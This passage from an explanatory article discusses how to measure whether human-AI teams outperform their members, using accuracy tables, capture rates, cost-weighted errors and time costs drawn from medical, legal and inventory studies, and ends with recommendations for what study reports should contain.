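| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% | −3.6 | 13.5 | −36% |
| Spinal X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% | +9.4 | 6.9 | 57% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 92.9% | −5.6 | 15.0 | −59% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 89.7% | −0.5 | 9.3 | −5% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | +1.6 | 10.4 | 13% |
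| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% | +3.4 | 6.8 | 33% |

All seven teams were more accurate than the clinicians alone, but only three were also more accurate than the AI alone. The X-ray team did best by a wide margin, although that study used only 12 images.

In the four cases without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they failed to correct its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

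Their own counts suggest that human correction also fails when people overrule the AI too often, not only when they stop overruling it. The teams in those four cases were hurt by rejecting 59 to 84 percent of useful advice. Their clinicians kept a right diagnosis against wrong advice 85 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 64, 78 and 90 percent in the three successful cases, so the unsuccessful teams were, if anything, better at resisting the AI's mistakes.

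A more accurate AI also makes the condition harder to meet even if people behave as before, as the example with the 92 percent AI shows. A strong AI may still make people less willing to disagree with it over months of use. Testing that would require the same clinicians to work with both a weaker and a stronger AI.

### Studies that publish only averages

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated the benchmark for the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, using the answers of people who worked without the AI:

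| Task | People | AI | Team | Oracle | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 38% |
| Judging beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 36% |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 21% |

The teams beat both members on all three tasks. But on each of the 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The LSAT result may also depend on the 20 questions chosen. When Riedl and Weidmann treated them as a sample of possible LSAT questions, the interval for the team's advantage over its better member ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points.

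Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who discussed questions with one of two older chatbots. People alone scored 55.5 percent, GPT-4o 71 percent and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points and Llama by 16. But the Llama teams gained more over their better member, about 16 points compared with 8 or 9 for the GPT-4o teams, because GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people alone.

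Other researchers publish only averages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant for courts that handle debt claims. It helps them review default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, checks a case against seven legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 5.3 points more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those who did not.

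The researchers report the accuracy of the unaided students, the assistant and the team, but not the best possible performance. The three accuracies were 78, 87 and 88 percent for judging whether the claim gave a proven date of last payment and came within the time limit. Given the first two figures, the best possible performance could be anywhere from 87 to 100 percent, so the team may have used every right answer available or fallen up to 12 points short. The unaided students reviewed the same cases as the assistant, so the researchers could resolve this by publishing how often each was right when the other was wrong.

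### Ratios with small denominators

Worledge and colleagues report an "amplification" ratio, which divides the team's gain over unaided students by the gap between the students and the assistant. It was highest, at 3.00, for checking that the defendant had agreed to the debt. But the gap there was one percentage point, or about two of 204 case reviews, so if the assistant had got two more right, the ratio would have halved to 1.5.

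The capture rate has the same weakness when headroom is small, and headroom shrinks as AI improves because it cannot exceed the AI's error rate. Suppose a test has 500 questions and people are right on 60 percent of those the AI misses:

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Headroom | Change in capture rate from one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 60 questions | 1.7 points |
| 95% | 25 | 15 questions | 6.7 points |
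| 99% | 5 | 3 questions | 33 points |

When an AI is right 99 percent of the time, one lucky answer could raise the capture rate from zero to 33 percent. Researchers should therefore publish the counts behind the ratio. The 4.7 percent that Xu and colleagues found is easier to judge as 4 questions out of 85.

### Giving serious errors more weight

Plain accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one error each. The default-judgment study shows how much this can hide. On whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, accuracy barely changed, from 90 percent without the assistant to 91 percent with it, and the amplification ratio was the lowest of the seven, at 0.17. The published error rates imply roughly these counts:

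| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases missed, out of 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Valid cases wrongly rejected, out of 186 | 13 | 18 |
| Total errors | 20 | 19 |
| Cost if a missed defect counts five times as much | 48 | 23 |

Students with the assistant caught almost every defect but wrongly rejected a few more valid claims. If letting a defendant pay too much is five times as bad as sending a valid claim back, the assistant halved the total harm from errors. The weight of five is only an illustration, and 18 defects are too few for a precise estimate.

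In general, the score to minimise is

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{c_{\text{miss}}\times\text{misses} + c_{\text{false}}\times\text{false alarms}}{\text{number of cases}},$$

where the two values of *c* are the costs of each kind of error. The shortfall becomes the team's average cost minus the oracle's. If misses cost more, a miss that both members share raises the oracle's cost more than a shared false alarm does.

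Researchers also have to choose the better member again, because weighting the errors can change which one it is. An AI that misses 10 tumours and raises 20 false alarms makes fewer errors than a doctor who misses 4 and raises 50. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the doctor is better, with a weighted total of 90 against the AI's 120. Since people will disagree about the weights, a study should show whether its conclusion holds under several reasonable sets of weights.

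For some tasks, profit determines the weights. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants decided how much stock to order in a simulated business, where unsold goods cost money and running out of stock means lost sales. People using a standard ordering formula scored 0.466 on a scale of relative profit, an LLM using the same formula scored 0.482, and people advised by the LLM scored 0.534.

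An average gain like this could come from a few people who benefited a lot. No participant played the same game both with and without the LLM, so Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of scores in each condition. If 80 percent of people would score below some level without the LLM and only 30 percent do with it, at least half must have improved. Using similar reasoning, they estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of participants, depending on the game, did better with the LLM than either they or the LLM would have done alone.

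### Counting the person's time

A team that beats the AI by one point may not be worthwhile if a specialist has to review every case. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of the collaboration from the gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{gain over the better member} - \lambda \times \text{cost}.$$

The cost can be measured in minutes or money, and λ (lambda) is the smallest gain the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose human review of 100 cases corrects a net 2 errors and takes 150 minutes. If the institution wants at least one correction for every 50 minutes, λ is 0.02 and the net gain is 2 − (0.02 × 150) = −1, so the review is not worth the time. A hospital and a forensic laboratory could reasonably choose different values of λ, but each should publish its choice.

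A team can also be valuable because it saves time. The Los Angeles court that took part in the default-judgment study handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, at about four minutes each. If staff saved 25.9 percent of that time, as the students did, the court would gain about 500 hours a year even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Past accuracy as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues also object to treating complementarity as the main test of a good team. Researchers can measure it only after they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether the AI is right about the next patient. A person and an AI who both perform poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. No team can achieve it with a perfect AI, even though a person who always followed that AI would never be wrong.

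The first two objections also apply to the shortfall. A team of a weak person and a weak AI has a low benchmark, so it can come close to that benchmark and still be wrong most of the time. The third objection does not apply, since a team that always follows a perfect AI has no shortfall.

The proposed remedy comes from *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. The process here includes the person, the AI and the procedure they use to reach a decision. A record of complementarity is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the data and the task meet the standards of the field, and whether the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and retests the system after updates.

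This gives patients and regulators better grounds for trust than a single accuracy comparison, especially when an update could make old results irrelevant. But Ferrario and colleagues offer no formula for weighing each kind of evidence, and they expect the weights to vary with the setting, so two inspectors could agree on all the facts about a hospital and still disagree about whether its process is reliable enough.

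### What a report should contain

Researchers often collect more than they publish. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Yet 20 of them recorded people's first answers, so nearly all could have published the full counts. A report that lets readers apply any of these yardsticks should contain:

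- the number of cases in each of the eight patterns, separately for each task
- the accuracy of the person, the AI, the team and the oracle on the same questions, with intervals that allow for a different choice of people and questions
- when comparing interventions, a common benchmark from people who saw none of them
- the number of each kind of error, and the cost weights if the report uses any
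- the time people spent with and without the AI
- the version of the AI, how the researchers chose the questions, and whether people learned if their answers were right
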